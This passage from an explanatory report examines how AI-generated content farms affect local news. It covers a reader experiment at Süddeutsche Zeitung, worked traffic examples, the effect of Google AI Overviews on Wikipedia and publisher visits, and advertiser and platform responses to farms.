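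The AI quiz made people more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). It also slightly reduced their trust in every outlet, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The researchers estimated this drop at 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 working paper and about half that in the 2026 presentation.

Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. In the three days after the quiz, their daily visits rose by about 2.5% relative to the other group, or one extra visit a day for every nine readers. Over two weeks, the gain averaged about 1.5%. After five months, about 12 more of every 1,000 readers in the AI group were still subscribers, so roughly a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues estimate that this was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

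The researchers use a simple model to explain how trust can fall while demand rises. Readers want accurate information, and AI makes every source less accurate, but a good newspaper is affected less because it can check material. Suppose AI adds ten errors per 100 stories on an ordinary site and four on a careful one. Both get worse, but the careful site's advantage grows by six errors per 100 stories.

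This result is good for *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but it doesn't show that content farms lose readers, because the researchers measured visits to the newspaper and did not report visits to farms. People can read both kinds of site, as most daily visitors to AI-generated sites in France do. A reader who opens one more newspaper article may just spend a little longer online.

The people who visited more after the quiz were also unlike readers in an underserved niche. They were heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change. Someone in a county without a newspaper may value reliable local news just as highly after such a quiz, but has no local newspaper to visit.

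It is also unclear how long the effects last. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger trial, which ended in October 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers of a German outlet. That trial should give a more precise estimate of the effect on subscriptions.

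### When new reporting helps a farm

Many farms rewrite other people's reporting, as Prism News did in northern Michigan, so a new newsroom gives them more to copy. Whether a farm gains or loses depends on how many of the newsroom's stories cover subjects the farm could not have written about before.

Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 stories, and 1,000 people search for each subject. The farm already ranked first on 40 of the subjects and had nothing on the other 60. The newsroom takes first place on all 100, and the farm copies every story and takes second place. With the same click rates as before, the farm's visits change like this:

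| | Visits to the farm before | Visits to the farm after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 subjects it already covered | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 60 new subjects | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The farm gains 3,000 visits because more than half of the subjects were new to it. Copying the 60 new stories costs only $3, at 5 cents each. Original reporting, which an underserved county needs most, also gives a farm the most new material.

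The example shows that a farm's traffic can rise after a newsroom opens, even when the newsroom ranks first for everything it writes. It may be too pessimistic, because the farm's traffic would fall if the search engine recognised the copies and left them out. Readers are better off either way, since most of them now click on a reliable page.

### AI summaries and publishers' income

Publishers of reliable content need revenue, and AI summaries in search results can reduce visits to their sites. Google's AI Overviews place an AI-written answer above the ordinary results, with links to a few sources. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024.

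Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how AI Overviews affected Wikipedia's search traffic. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and made a similar comparison with the French versions. Most readers of the German and French editions lived in countries where AI Overviews were not yet standard. From May to December 2024, monthly search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

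The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If all the lost visits were American, American search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14%.

Wikipedia doesn't carry advertising, so it can survive a fall in visits that would hurt a commercial publisher. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers reported a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. The two sites are extreme cases, and the survey can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative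 AI* (2025) shows that direct visits to news sites also fell after May 2024, which AI Overviews can't easily explain because those readers didn't come through a search engine.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of a feedback loop in which publishers with fewer visits produce less of the material the summaries depend on. Earlier services that only linked to articles tended to increase publishers' traffic. Spanish publishers, for instance, lost traffic when Google News closed in Spain.

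AI summaries take visits from farms too. The county farm with costs of $385 would become unprofitable if it lost 36% of its revenue, but the one with costs of $100 could lose 83% and still cover its costs. For a newsroom that barely breaks even, any drop in revenue would mean a loss. Farms that get their readers from Google Discover or Facebook rather than search would lose little. AI summaries therefore probably do more harm to reliable publishers than to the cheapest farms, though nobody appears to have measured their effect on farms.

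### Start-ups and one-person newsrooms

New local news sites could supply some of the missing content. Ashland's nonprofit site shows that one can grow even while a fake newspaper operates in the same town. But by Medill's counts, newspapers are closing more than twice as fast as start-ups appear, and because start-ups tend to open in cities, they seldom fill the largest gaps.

AI could make local newsrooms viable in smaller places by letting one person do work that used to take several. Software can transcribe a three-hour council meeting, search hundreds of pages of planning documents or turn an article into a short video. If this reduced the cost of covering the county in the earlier example from $150,000 to $60,000 a year, a newsroom with $6,000 in advertising revenue would need 540 readers paying $100 a year, instead of 1,440. In a county of 10,000 people, that is about one resident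 in 19.

This is possible but not easy. In Medill's survey, 15% of people in news deserts already subscribed or donated to a newspaper somewhere, so some might pay for a local one. How much AI saves depends on how much checking its work needs. A reporter who published AI drafts without checking them would add to the problem.

One reporter writing two stories a day, five days a week, would still publish only about 520 a year, compared with the farm's 7,300. Those 520 could drive the farm out if they covered the subjects that bring in most of its revenue. But the reporter would then have less time for subjects that few people search for, such as a council's drainage contract, even though these may matter a great deal to a county.

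### Removal and advertising

Publishing reliable content is a slow way to hurt an operator with many sites, because someone who runs farms in 1,000 counties loses very little when a newsroom opens in one of them. A loss of advertising affects all 1,000 at once. The county farm with costs of $385 needs about $6.40 per thousand views to break even, so it would close if advertisers' average payment fell from $10 to $6. The farm with costs of $100 would survive until the payment fell below about $1.70.

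Advertisers can do this without judging individual articles, by buying space only on sites they have approved. But a new one-person newsroom is unlikely to be on those lists, so the policy could hurt the publishers that underserved places need. It would also have no effect on farms funded by political money or link sales.

When a platform removes a farm, the farm immediately loses its readers there, but the operator can return under another name. Removal also leaves the data void unfilled, which is why Golebiewski and boyd favour adding good pages.

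Removing farms and publishing reliable pages may therefore work best together. Just after a platform removes a farm, a reliable page needs few links to rank first, and the operator's replacement site has no links unless it uses an old address. If nobody publishes a reliable page during that time, the replacement can take the farm's old place in the results.
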